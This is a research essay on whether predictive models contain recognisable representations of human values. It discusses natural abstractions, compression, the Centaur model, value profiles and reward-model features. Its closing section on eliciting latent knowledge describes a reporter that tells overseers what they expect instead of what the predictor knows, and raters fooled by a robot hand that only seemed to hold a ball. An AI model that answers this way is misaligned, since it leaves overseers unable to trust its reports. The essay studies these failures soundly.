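John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) makes a case for simplicity. It is about the *embedding* of values, meaning the rule that says which part or function of a model represents them. The argument runs as follows:

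1. A model that simulated every molecule of Ines and her surroundings would predict everything she does. Her values would be in it in exactly the way they are in her.
2. The simulation would only keep track of molecules. Anybody who wanted to use her values, for example as a goal for another system, would still have to supply the embedding.
3. A simulated forest contains trees in the same way and does not point them out either. Yet some neural networks that learned only by prediction have a simple embedding of trees, such as one neuron or a weighted sum of a few neurons' activity.
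4. This is probably because the networks are too small to keep track of everything. They keep summaries of whatever matters at a distance, and "tree" is such a summary.
5. "Human" is a summary of the same kind, and a person's values are part of what it contains, much as a branching pattern is part of what we know about a tree.
6. So a wide range of systems trained for prediction probably have a simple embedding of human values.

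The fourth step depends on noise. The exact position of a molecule in a tree affects the air beside it, but the random motion of the air drowns out that effect long before it reaches someone across the field. The tree's height and species still make a difference to that person. Wentworth calls a concept a *natural abstraction* if it summarises everything about a thing that matters far away and hardly depends on exactly what we count as "far away".

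Wentworth argues that human values could be a natural abstraction even though evolution assembled them messily, from whatever drives happened to help our ancestors reproduce. A tree is just as messy inside, he says, and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He put the probability that human values are one at about 70 per cent. If they are, he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that further training would produce a system that pursued them. Multiplying the two gives 7 to 14 per cent, in line with his overall estimate of about 10.

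Wentworth later explained that the 70 per cent was mostly about the things people care about. He had become more confident that those are natural abstractions, and put the probability at 85 per cent or more. He was less sure about values themselves, because they can differ widely between cultures. This distinction matters for Ines because any good model of commuters will have concepts for a short journey, a straight road and a habit, and the habit account and the straight-road account both use all three. The accounts differ on how much she cares about each thing, and a model could have every concept she uses without recording that.

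The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they cover only models that predict people. A system could be good enough at physics to design a fusion reactor without containing any information about what people want. The evidence about trees comes from images, so it does not show that a network trained on sounds would have the same concept. One critic also predicted that two networks trained on different pictures would classify saplings, logs and plastic Christmas trees differently. Such differences would hardly matter to a forester, but they would matter for values because the borderline cases are where a designer needs help.

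The argument from limited capacity also gets weaker as computers improve. We treat a coin toss as a fifty-fifty chance because we can't track the air currents, and a system that could track them wouldn't need those odds. Similarly, a powerful enough model might predict Ines from finer details without needing the concept of what she wants. Present systems are nowhere near simulating her molecules, so the argument may hold for a long time.

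### Compressing 10,000 choices

Prediction and compression are closely related, because a program that can predict the next item in a record can store the record in less space. So we can ask what patterns a compressor would use to shorten a record of somebody's choices.

Suppose a researcher shows Ines two dishes at a time from a menu of twenty, and records which one she picks, 10,000 times. A plain list takes one bit per choice, or 10,000 bits. A compressor could instead store a utility for each dish, a number for how much she likes it, together with one error rate. At 10 bits each, these 21 numbers take 210 bits. The compressor then predicts that she will pick the dish with the higher utility. If this is right 90 per cent of the time, an efficient code spends log₂(1/0.9), or 0.152 bits, on each choice that fits the prediction and log₂(1/0.1), or 3.322 bits, on each exception:

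9,000 × 0.152 + 1,000 × 3.322 ≈ 4,690 bits

The whole file takes about 4,900 bits, less than half the length of the list. Random choices would almost never compress that much, so the compression reflects a real pattern in Ines's choices.

If we reverse every utility, so that her favourite dish gets the lowest number, and change the error rate from 10 to 90 per cent, the file describes a woman who nine times out of ten picks the dish she likes less. It still has 21 numbers of 10 bits each and makes the same predictions, so it also takes 4,900 bits. The reversed accounts discussed under Kolmogorov complexity could differ in length from the originals by a minus sign or two, but here the lengths are equal.

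A better compressor would find more structure in Ines's choices but still not separate her values from her errors. Suppose she passes over the dish with the higher utility 2 per cent of the time when it comes first and 18 per cent of the time when it comes second. If each order occurs equally often, storing two error rates instead of one adds 10 bits but reduces the encoded choices to about 4,110 bits, so the file shrinks to about 4,330 bits. The saving is evidence that order affects her choices. The two rates would be the same whether she is careless about the second dish or likes taking whatever comes first, as Joe in the cafeteria perhaps did.

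We can label part of the file by assuming that people mostly pick the food they like. This is a normative assumption, and it is surely true for lunch. It rules out the reversed file, but it leaves the effect of order unlabeled.

### Predicting people without using their values

A compressor might not store utilities. Twenty dishes make 190 pairs, so a table that lists which dish Ines usually takes from each pair needs 190 bits, plus 10 for the error rate. The total of 200 bits is ten fewer than the utilities take, and the predictions are the same. The table can also record circular choices, which no set of utilities can produce. A ranking of the dishes would be shorter than either, at about 61 bits, but it works only if her choices are consistent enough to rank.

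Sceptics have made this into a general argument against looking for the one right model of people:

1. A realistic model of people has to allow for mistakes, and this gives it more ways to explain any action.
2. A model flexible enough to learn what people really value is therefore also flexible enough to predict them in some other way, with nothing in it that works as a value does in human thinking.
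3. Training for accuracy does not favour the version with values.

*Regularisation* techniques push a network towards simpler solutions during training. They might lead it to describe people by their wants, if that is the simple way to describe them. The sceptics doubt it, because the human way of describing people is vague and full of exceptions. A training penalty that favoured it would have to be complicated too, and writing that penalty or learning it from data is a problem of the same kind. They suspect that a designer would have to train a system explicitly to think about people as people do.

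An experiment in astronomy shows that the second step can happen in practice. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network that learned to predict the paths of planets very accurately. To test which force law it had learned, the researchers gave it a small amount of new information and looked at how it extrapolated. The forces it predicted did not match Newton's law or any other sensible law. It seemed to have learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks instead of Newton's law, even though that law is short and explains every orbit.

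But a network trained only on orbits has to predict only orbits. A compact representation of what people want is much more useful to a model that has to predict what they buy, say, vote for and regret. For a menu of a hundred dishes, a table of the choice between every pair takes 4,950 bits, while utilities for all the dishes take only 1,000. As the options multiply, the more compact form is therefore the one that resembles wants. The sceptics' argument shows that a predictor can do without values, but not that one trained on nearly everything people write will do so.

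### Concepts that two models must share

Mathematicians have begun to work out when two models of the same data must contain the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make identical predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different *latent variables*, meaning quantities that neither of them observes directly. They call a latent variable *natural* if it meets two conditions:

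- *Mediation*: once we know the latent variable, one part of the world tells us nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out the latent variable.

The temperature of a gas at rest is a good example. We can measure it in any corner of the container, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about how the molecules move in one corner by observing those in another.

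Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent's latent variable is natural, it can be calculated from the other agent's, as long as the other agent's also satisfies mediation. This is because whatever the two parts have in common must pass through the other agent's latent variable, and that includes the natural one, which can be calculated from either part. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of latent variable comes with this guarantee. The other agent could use one whole part of the world as its latent variable, since that trivially satisfies mediation. Anything guaranteed to be calculable from the other agent's latent variable must therefore be calculable from each part alone, which is redundancy. Both results still hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met.

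We can apply the theorem to Ines's lunches by splitting the 10,000 choices into two halves. Each pair of dishes comes up about 26 times in each half, so either half almost certainly shows which dish she usually takes. Once we know this and her error rates, one half gives us no further help in predicting the other. The theorem's two conditions therefore roughly hold, so any model that predicts her equally well and explains what the halves have in common must contain this information in some form. That partly answers the sceptics, since anybody can work out her ranking from the table of pairs, even though it contains no utilities.

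The theorem supports presence much better than the other two claims. It implies that a translation exists, but the translation could be very long. The theorem also doesn't pick out her values. Her ranking and its reverse can each be calculated from the other, so if one is natural, the other is too. Her tendency to take the first dish also appears in both halves, so it is part of the same latent variable as her tastes.

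A different division of the evidence would better separate Ines's tastes from the effect of menu order. Suppose one part is her choices from the menu and the other is how much she enjoys each dish when she tastes it blindfolded. Her ranking of the dishes would show up in both parts, but the effect of order would show up only in her choices, so the natural latent variable would include her tastes and leave out the effect of order. Somebody still has to decide that blind tasting is the right comparison, though, and a person who really enjoys taking the first thing on offer could object that it leaves out something she values. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that a natural latent variable does not always exist. If Ines wants one thing at work and another at home, her choices in the two settings may not share a single ranking.

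A newer theory, devised by Sam Eisenstat, generalises this result. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) introduces it by pointing out that the shortest file may be unreadable, since only its length matters. Eisenstat instead measures how much text one has to look up to answer particular questions. The theory can be pictured as an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of a visitor's questions, and the measure is the total amount of text fetched. Fluid mechanics and population growth both use differential equations, so it is efficient to give differential equations their own notebook.

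*Elementary Condensation*, a 2026 blog post by Jan Kirchner, gives a small example. A coin flip determines whether the topic is animals or tools, and each of three words is then drawn from two options on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Storing one word by itself takes 2 bits. If we store the words separately, answering a question about two of them takes 4 bits, although those two together contain only 3 because they share a topic. If we store the topic once, answering the question takes 3 bits.

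Eisenstat proved that any two ways of organising the same material that are close to optimal will contain roughly the same concepts. *A summary of Condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latent variables is a special case of this result. It also gives the example of a set of 36 points in four clusters. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones does perfectly on the set as a whole, but badly on most questions about a few of the points, because it has no variable for the centre of a cluster. Language models learn by predicting each word from the words before it, so their accuracy alone doesn't show that they have organised what they know into concepts like the cluster centres.

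Condensation would not separate Ines's values from her habits without help either. Two models have to agree on their concepts only if they answer the same questions. If all the questions are about what Ines will do, the models will represent her habits for the same reason as her wishes, because both help predict her actions. To separate them, somebody would have to add a question such as "Which road would serve her best?" and supply the right answers, which nobody has. The theory is also young. Demski notes that a perfect organisation of the data is not always possible and that the theory does not account for how much computation is needed. Kirchner made some first attempts to apply it to small language models but did not test whether two good representations agree. *Research directions in condensation* sets out further work on the agreement result, which it calls the objectivity theorem.

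In related machine learning work, *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that hidden concepts are identifiable if the classes of data differ enough from each other, without assumptions about what kind of concepts they are. For menus, this suggests comparing people with different tastes who see the dishes in the same order, and comparing the same people's choices when the order changes. Such comparisons could separate the effect of order from the effect of taste, but calling either effect a mistake would require a further judgement.

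*Abstractions are not Natural* questions the whole approach, arguing that when two systems use the same concepts, the reason is almost entirely that the systems themselves are alike. Defenders of natural abstractions reply that people who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they see some. That example is consistent with both views, because people are already alike. Both sides would expect networks trained on human writing to have human-like concepts. They disagree more about systems that learn from other kinds of data.

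### How many numbers it takes to describe what people want

Whether anyone could find values in a model may depend on how complicated values are. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that they had better be simple. It uses a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for the number of demonstrations, m, that a system needs in order to learn from an expert:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

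Here k is the number of features that the expert cares about, and γ is the discount factor, which determines how far ahead she looks. The post allows an error ε of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, δ. The formula then gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| How far ahead the expert looks | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
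| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that complex values would be hopeless to learn, because nobody will ever watch 21 billion demonstrations. It suggests that human values avoid this problem because human motivation evolved to run through a small number of channels in the brain. On this view, the inconsistency of human values is encouraging, because a summary that discards information will contain inconsistencies.

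The calculation does not support such a strong conclusion. The formula gives a number of demonstrations that is always enough, but fewer may be enough too. People learn a friend's tastes from a handful of choices, far fewer than the smallest figure in the table. More importantly, the formula guarantees that the system will do nearly as well as the expert by her own reward function, and a system can do that by imitating her without learning that function. With 120 million of Ines's journeys, it would learn to take the motorway but might not learn why she does.

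After training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code, some language models begin to behave badly in general, and researchers have found that one or a few directions in a model's internal activity can control this behavior. Commenters on the post discussed this evidence, and one took it as a sign that morality occupies a very small part of the model and perhaps has a simple structure.

Another replied that a model probably also has a single direction for "elephant". We still could not explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them by sending one 16-bit number. The direction works because the rest of the network already contains what the model has learned about elephants. The same is true of Ines's lunches. A model could represent how much she likes the dish in front of her with one internal number, but it would need the 200 bits of utilities to calculate that number.

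The first commenter accepted most of this, but argued that the content can't be enormous either, because models of about eight gigabytes contain a fair approximation of goodness along with everything else they store. Eight gigabytes is 64 billion bits, which still leaves room for a lot of complexity. The commenter also guessed that fewer than ten directions would account for most of the differences in how people judge actions. Researchers could test this. By the post's estimate, if values have about ten dimensions, a model's predictions of people's judgements should stop improving much after about 150 comparisons.

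The channels in the brain don't settle the question either, since upbringing and experience can build complicated values on simple innate rewards. A small number of directions would make values easier to find in a model, whatever their content, but no easier to recognise as values, because a bias can also have its own direction. In the lunch example, a model can represent the effect of order with one extra number.

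### Several things called values

Wentworth was not confident that researchers would recognise the embedding if they saw it. He wrote that "we don't even know the type signature of the thing we're looking for", meaning that nobody knows whether to look for a score for each outcome, a ranking or something quite different.

Someone looking for human values inside a good predictor might also find too many candidates. Charlie Steiner argues in *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them* that people describe each other in many ways, for different purposes, and that several of the resulting concepts are called "human values". If any of these is a natural abstraction, most of them probably are, and the boundaries between them may be blurry. A good predictor of Ines would need to represent what she reaches for, what she says she wants, what she would say to her boss and what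 her sister thinks is good for her. Each helps to predict something, and each could reasonably be called her values.

Other quantities correlate with values in the data. One critic of Wentworth's argument listed the amount of dopamine in people's brains, the curve of their lips when they smile and the money in their bank accounts. All of these tend to increase when people get what they want, so a part of a model that tracks one of them could be mistaken for a part that tracks values. The mistake would become clear when a powerful system began to pursue that quantity and, for example, produced smiles that had nothing to do with what anybody wanted. Similarly, a predictor may represent a person's cycle of bingeing and fasting as one stable pattern, although the person endorses only eating less.

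*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others. The most natural one would be a minimal model that captures what models of human values have in common, and most learning systems would tend to arrive at it. A commenter asked what such a model could be used for, and the reply was that a powerful system could safely pursue it.

That may be right about catastrophes, but the common core leaves out whatever the models disagree about. A navigation app that relied on it would never send Ines off a cliff, but it would have no basis for choosing between the two roads.

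## What models trained on human choices have been found to contain

Researchers have trained neural networks on millions of human choices, so we can check the claims of presence, simplicity and recognisability against real models. The evidence for presence is good. There is some evidence for simplicity, mostly from cases where researchers built in a readable part or asked for a description in words. There is almost no evidence for recognisability, because nobody appears to have tested whether a part of such a network represents what people want rather than just what they will choose.

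### A utility curve learned from 10,000 gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, asked people online to choose between pairs of gambles. They used 9,831 pairs, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset, and paid each person according to one of her choices, picked at random. They then trained a series of networks on the results, giving each more freedom than the last. One of the simplest could learn only a utility curve u, which says how much each payoff is worth to people. It had to use the curve in a fixed way:

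value of a gamble = sum of (u(payoff) × probability)

The network then turned these values into predicted choices by the rule of noisy rationality. The other networks had fewer restrictions:

| What the network could learn | Pairs for which it predicted the more popular gamble |
|---|---|
| A utility curve | 81.4% |
| A utility curve and a curve that distorts probabilities | 82.3% |
| Two curves of each kind, and when to use which | 84.2% |
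| Anything | 84.8% |

The learned utility curve looked much like the ones economists had drawn by hand. Each extra dollar added less utility than the one before, and losses did not mirror gains. It also predicted choices better than the economists' formulas did. Anyone can plot this curve because the researchers reserved a place for it in the model, as Google's designers did for the reward in their route model. The network that was free to learn any decision rule predicted best, but nobody extracted a utility curve from it. Its internal activity did group the gambles according to which curve the two-curve model used for them, so it contained some of the same structure.

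Even the built-in curve does not separate values from errors. One of the two utility curves in the third model counts losses more heavily than gains. Suppose Ines counts losses double and refuses an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, because she values the bet at (12 − 20) / 2 = −4. If losing money hurts her twice as much as winning it pleases her, she is right to refuse. But if she cares about every dollar equally and exaggerates losses by mistake, each refusal costs her a dollar on average. The doubling goes into the utility curve in both cases, because that curve includes anything that changes the effect of a payoff. Anything that changes the effect of a probability goes into the probability curve. The model therefore separates payoffs from probabilities, and either curve could contain a bias.

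The largest gain in accuracy came from letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other gamble offered. This dependence might be another bias, or it might mean that many people have no fixed preference about a gamble considered alone, as Infante and colleagues suspected of Joe and his cake.

### Separating guesses from choices

One part of the two-curve model is something like a component for errors. When every outcome of one gamble beats every outcome of the other, the model does not use its utility curves and predicts that a fixed share of people will pick the worse gamble. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) learned more about these errors in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* by comparing the online participants with 446 people who had made similar choices in university laboratories.

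Networks trained on the choices of one group, either laboratory or online participants, predicted the other group's choices poorly. The groups differed most when one gamble was clearly better, meaning it gave at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum. For nearly all such pairs, 84 to 100 per cent of laboratory participants chose the better gamble, compared with 62 to 97 per cent of online participants.

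Thomas and colleagues then took the network trained on laboratory choices and added two numbers to it. They supposed that 27.6 per cent of the online participants were guessing, and that the rest chose as people did in the laboratory but less reliably, with the logarithm of their odds shrunk to 62 per cent of its size. For a gamble that 95 per cent of people choose in the laboratory, the second adjustment gives 86 per cent, and adding the guessers brings it down to 76:

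0.724 × 86% + 0.276 × 50% ≈ 76%

These two numbers closed more than half of the gap in accuracy between the laboratory network and networks trained on the online choices themselves.

This result separates some error from preference, but the error is random noise, which is the easier kind to separate. Doing so also required a second group of people for comparison and the principle that nobody wants the worse gamble, neither of which the online choices could supply. Even calling a choice "guessing" is an interpretation, because someone who clicks at random to finish a dull task sooner may be getting what she wants.

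Thomas and colleagues also tried a standard automatic method for explaining networks, which estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction. It highlighted the raw payoffs and probabilities, but did not lead them in any straightforward way to the idea of one gamble being better than another, which they already knew from economics.

*OptScientist* (2026), a system that searches for readable formulas, also starts from human concepts. For a dataset of about half a million repeated choices between gambles, it first constructed variables from existing theories of decision-making, such as each option's average payoff. It then found several useful quantities, including one that compares the payoffs a person received with what she might have received. A person who responds to such comparisons may be learning sensibly if she does not know the odds, or chasing luck if she does, and the formula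 would look the same in both cases.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, the most ambitious model of human choice so far. The researchers transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain English, including 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Llama, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice from everything the participant had seen and done up to that point. They kept Llama's parameters fixed and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total.

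For participants who were not in its training data, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64 per cent, on a logarithmic average, to the choice each person made. The figure was 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training and 57 per cent for specialised psychological models. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised model in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had such a model. It also did well on some experiments that differed from those in its training. For example, its training included a task about spaceships looking for treasure, and it could still predict people's choices when magic carpets replaced the spaceships. It also predicted people's answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although its training included no such problems.

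Binz and colleagues then compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people doing other versions of the spaceship task. They fitted a formula that predicted activity in each brain region from Centaur's internal numbers. It predicted more accurately than the same kind of formula based on Llama's numbers, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. In a second comparison, with people reading short sentences, the improvement was barely significant.

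A formula that can draw on all of a model's internal numbers shows only that they carry information related to brain activity. It doesn't show what each number represents, or that Centaur has parts like ours, such as one for what a person wants. If Ines's brain and a network both track which road she is about to take, the two will match whether she takes it out of habit or because she prefers it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises the more general inference that a model that matches people's behaviour shares their mechanisms.

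### Does Centaur pay attention to the task?

Some critics suspected that Centaur hardly used the descriptions of the experiments. People tend to repeat their previous choice or alternate between options, and a model can use these patterns to predict choices without using any information about the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur could outperform specialised models even without a description of any task.

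Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts more drastically for the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. In one of these, people learn which trees to plant in which garden by pressing I to accept a tree or J to reject it. Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, whatever else the text said. A model that followed the order should have predicted J throughout, and so predicted people's choices very badly. Centaur kept predicting what people had actually done, and still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the record of key presses, Centaur beat the specialised models on two tasks.

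The test with the false order is less damaging than it looks. The participants never received that order, so a model that ignores it and works out the task from the rest of the transcript is predicting them correctly. The result with only key presses is more worrying, but it does not seem to be typical. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on the same data and removed information in stages, averaging the results over eight models and 27 experiments:

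| What was left in the transcript | Share of learned information kept |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| The sentence patterns and choices, with what people saw and earned blanked out | −12% |
| Only the choices | −26% |

A negative figure means the model did worse than if it had given every option the same probability. So on most tasks, these models depend heavily on what the participants saw and the results they got. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the predictions in a task where order carried no information, but it did change them in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer.

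So models of this kind use the right evidence, but they may not use it as people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues ran their own tests of Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025) reports that it could recall far more digits than people can. A limited memory is part of a human planner and explains many human mistakes. If Centaur predicts those mistakes without having the limit, it must produce them in some other way. The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that successful prediction is not explanation. Oh and Gobet agree, and they recommend using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all, so that psychologists can see how far their own theories fall short.

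### Has anyone found a utility inside Centaur?

Nobody appears to have done so. The closest work is a case study in which Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a readable model. Participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. A language model suggested that people count the positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This strategy predicted choices better than earlier theories but much worse than Centaur.

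The researchers therefore looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the strategy didn't. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third experts like product B. B wins 2 to 1 if positive ratings are counted equally. Another known strategy gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A wins 1 to 0.75. A model that blended the two strategies predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) describes a way to automate this kind of search.

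The case study recovered a planner, which describes how people combine ratings. We can call their method good or bad only by assuming that they want the better product. The researchers found the planner by comparing predictions, without examining Centaur's internals. They left its internal representations for later work, and Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* also gives a closer look inside the model as the next step. The questions it lists concern how people process information and make decisions, not which of those decisions serve them.

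Centaur's training data may be better suited to learning how people plan than to learning what they value. In many psychology experiments, the researcher sets the goal, for instance by awarding points, and then studies how people pursue it. The rewards are therefore known, as they were in the tasks from which Shah and colleagues' network learned how simulated walkers plan. Researchers could likewise treat Centaur as the planner and ask which goals would make it reproduce a person's choices in everyday life. This would again require people to plan the same way there as in the laboratory.

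### Can we find the errors by subtraction?

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a larger collection of experiments, with 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. They compared *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that companies had trained further to follow instructions or reason correctly. The further training nearly always made a model worse at predicting people's responses. In one family of models, the gap between the base models and the versions trained to follow instructions grew from 0.02 to 0.16 standard deviations over four generations.

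The gap was among the largest for reasoning problems. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases from text and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If so, we might hope to isolate the biases by comparing the two models and treating any choice that only the base model predicts as a mistake.

Subtracting one model from the other might work for arithmetic. But the gap was just as conspicuous in language experiments, such as deciding whether "seaplane" is a word, where there is little reason to think that the lost predictions were all of human errors. The trained models also differ from the base models in other ways the companies wanted, including tone and caution. Where subtraction does work, it works because somebody decided which answers were correct before the training began. Nobody has decided which answer is correct about Ines's road, so the two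 models might differ about her for many different reasons.

The same study found that giving a model a participant's age, sex, nationality, education and similar facts made almost no difference to how well it predicted that participant's choices. Evidence of what a particular person wants probably has to come from that person's own choices and statements.

### Describing a person in a few sentences

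In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used one language model to read a sample of a person's ratings, such as which remarks she finds offensive, and write a short description of her values. A second model then predicted her other ratings from the description alone. If the predictions are accurate, the description must have captured something about her.

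The researchers measured how much with a ratio:

share kept = (error without information − error with the profile) / (error without information − error with her ratings)

For example, the second model's average error might be 1.00 with no information about her, 0.80 with her sample of ratings, and 0.85 with the profile instead. The profile would then reduce the error by 0.15, compared with 0.20 for the ratings, so it would keep 75 per cent of the useful information. In all four large datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70 per cent. These percentages are shares of what the second model could learn from the sample, which may be a small part of what there is to know about her.

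Profiles are also easy to interpret. On whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, the second model put a 92 per cent probability on "moral" for a profile that stressed individual liberty, and 94 per cent on "immoral" for one that stressed the collective good. Another language model correctly matched pairs of profiles to pairs of predictions between 80 and 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

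These results support presence and simplicity more directly than anything found in Centaur. A few sentences contain most of the usable information, and anyone can read them. But they describe values because the first model was instructed to do so. In a dataset about toxic remarks, raters fell into two main groups, and one group's profile included a "high tolerance for offensive language". Some of those raters may be tolerant, but others may have read quickly or may seldom use the top of any scale. A bored rater who marks everything as harmless would get the same profile as a committed defender of free speech, and the profile would predict both well.

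Ines's profile might include the sentence "She values open, straight roads" or the sentence "She keeps to familiar routes and rarely reconsiders them." Either sentence would lead the second model to predict that she takes the motorway. A model prompted to look for values would presumably write the first sentence.

Sorensen and colleagues call the profiles guesses and note that several sets of values could fit the same ratings, in which case the model's choice among them may be arbitrary. One of their datasets has known values, but each "rater" in it is a single value, right or duty, with no habits or lapses of attention that could be mistaken for values. A proper test would need raters with known values and known biases. A researcher could start with simulated raters, programming some to be tolerant and others to be careless, and see whether the profiles distinguish the two groups.

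Sorensen and colleagues also propose letting people read and correct their own profiles, and they list as future work a study of how well people feel represented. That study would test the profiles against what people endorse, which measuring predictive accuracy cannot do. Many other simulations of individuals are tested only on prediction. *The AI interviewer* describes agents built from interviews with more than a thousand people. The agents reproduced those people's survey answers nearly as reliably as the people themselves did two weeks later. To match people this closely, an agent has to reproduce their confusions as well as their convictions.

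### Directions inside a network

In 2023, Pedro Freire, ChengCheng Tan and colleagues also looked for human values, specifically wellbeing, in a network's internal numbers (*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*). They used an OpenAI model to turn short descriptions of events in a person's life into lists of numbers, then found the single direction along which those lists varied most. Position along this direction correctly predicted which of two events people had judged more pleasant in about 74 per cent of cases. An older language model trained on thousands of such judgements was only slightly more accurate.

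This is good evidence of presence and simplicity for one ingredient of what people want. However, the direction tracks how pleasant an event sounds to most people, and the test counted their judgements as correct. If people overrate how happy a new car will make them, a direction that overrates it too will score well. The direction also doesn't describe any particular person. It could show that a short drive sounds nicer than a long one, but not whether Ines would give up her straight road for a shorter drive.

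More recent studies often use *sparse autoencoders*, which represent a network's activity as a long list of features, only a few of them active at any time. Researchers hope that each feature will have a recognisable meaning. *SAFER* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to *reward models*, which companies train to score an AI system's answers as human raters would. The paper notes that most earlier work of this kind studied models that generate text. It identifies safety-related features by comparing their activity on answers people preferred with their activity on answers people rejected.

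Such a comparison finds what raters respond to, including what fools them. When evaluators approved of a robot hand that only seemed to hold a ball, a feature for "looks as if it is holding the ball" would have stood out. Somebody who knew about the trick could recognise that feature as a source of error, but the difference in activity alone would not show that it was one.

To test for separation, a researcher needs cases in which people are known to have chosen against their own interests. Bernheim and colleagues' multiplication experiment would be suitable, since the larger payment was always the right choice. The researcher could train one simple formula to predict from a network's internal numbers which payment a person will take, and another to identify from the same numbers which payment is better for her. The test is whether the second formula stays right when the network predicts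 that she will choose the smaller payment.

Success on this test might only show that the network can multiply. A stricter version would give some participants a reason to want the smaller payment, so that the formula had to follow each person's goal, not just the amount. No published experiment on Centaur, value profiles or reward models seems to have done this. If one succeeded, it would show that a network can represent what people want separately from what they do, at least where the experimenter has set the goal. Applying the same formula to Ines's mornings would then give an answer, but we would have no known goal to check it against.

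## Getting a predictor to report what people want

A designer could train a network to answer questions and then ask it what Ines wants, instead of searching its internal numbers for the answer. But the network may learn to give the answers people expect, even when it has information they lack. Christiano and colleagues named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). They explain it using the example of a diamond, which is simpler than a person's wants because everyone agrees on what would make an answer wrong.

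### The diamond and the two reporters

The diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery. After training on past recordings, a *predictor* takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions by the machinery, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. A planning program tries many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one. The predicted video would look perfect. But to predict it correctly, the predictor presumably contains the information that the picture is there, which would make people reject the plan.

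A *reporter* is an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on recordings simple enough that they are sure what happened. Two quite different reporters would get a perfect score:

- The *direct translator* finds the internal quantities that correspond to the diamond and its location, and puts them into words.
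- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as its answer.

When a picture hides the theft, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If all the labels are correct, training favours neither, because people only labelled recordings they understood. But if a trick fools the labellers in 10 recordings out of 1,000, training favours the human simulator, because it matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator disagrees with those 10.

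Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer *honest* if it gives what the system considers most probable, whether or not it is true. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the system can learn, then every system that keeps doing as well as possible by the training objective, however circumstances change, simulates the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the training may still produce a simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere.

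The second result shows what can happen but not how likely it is. It also applies only to training that doesn't favour some equally capable systems over others. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the recorded behaviour fits more than one account of what produced it, so choosing between them requires some other reason.

Christiano and colleagues considered whether a penalty for complexity might favour the direct translator, since a human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. If the predictor tracks atoms and we ask how many people are in the room, the dictionary could be longer than the model of human reasoning.

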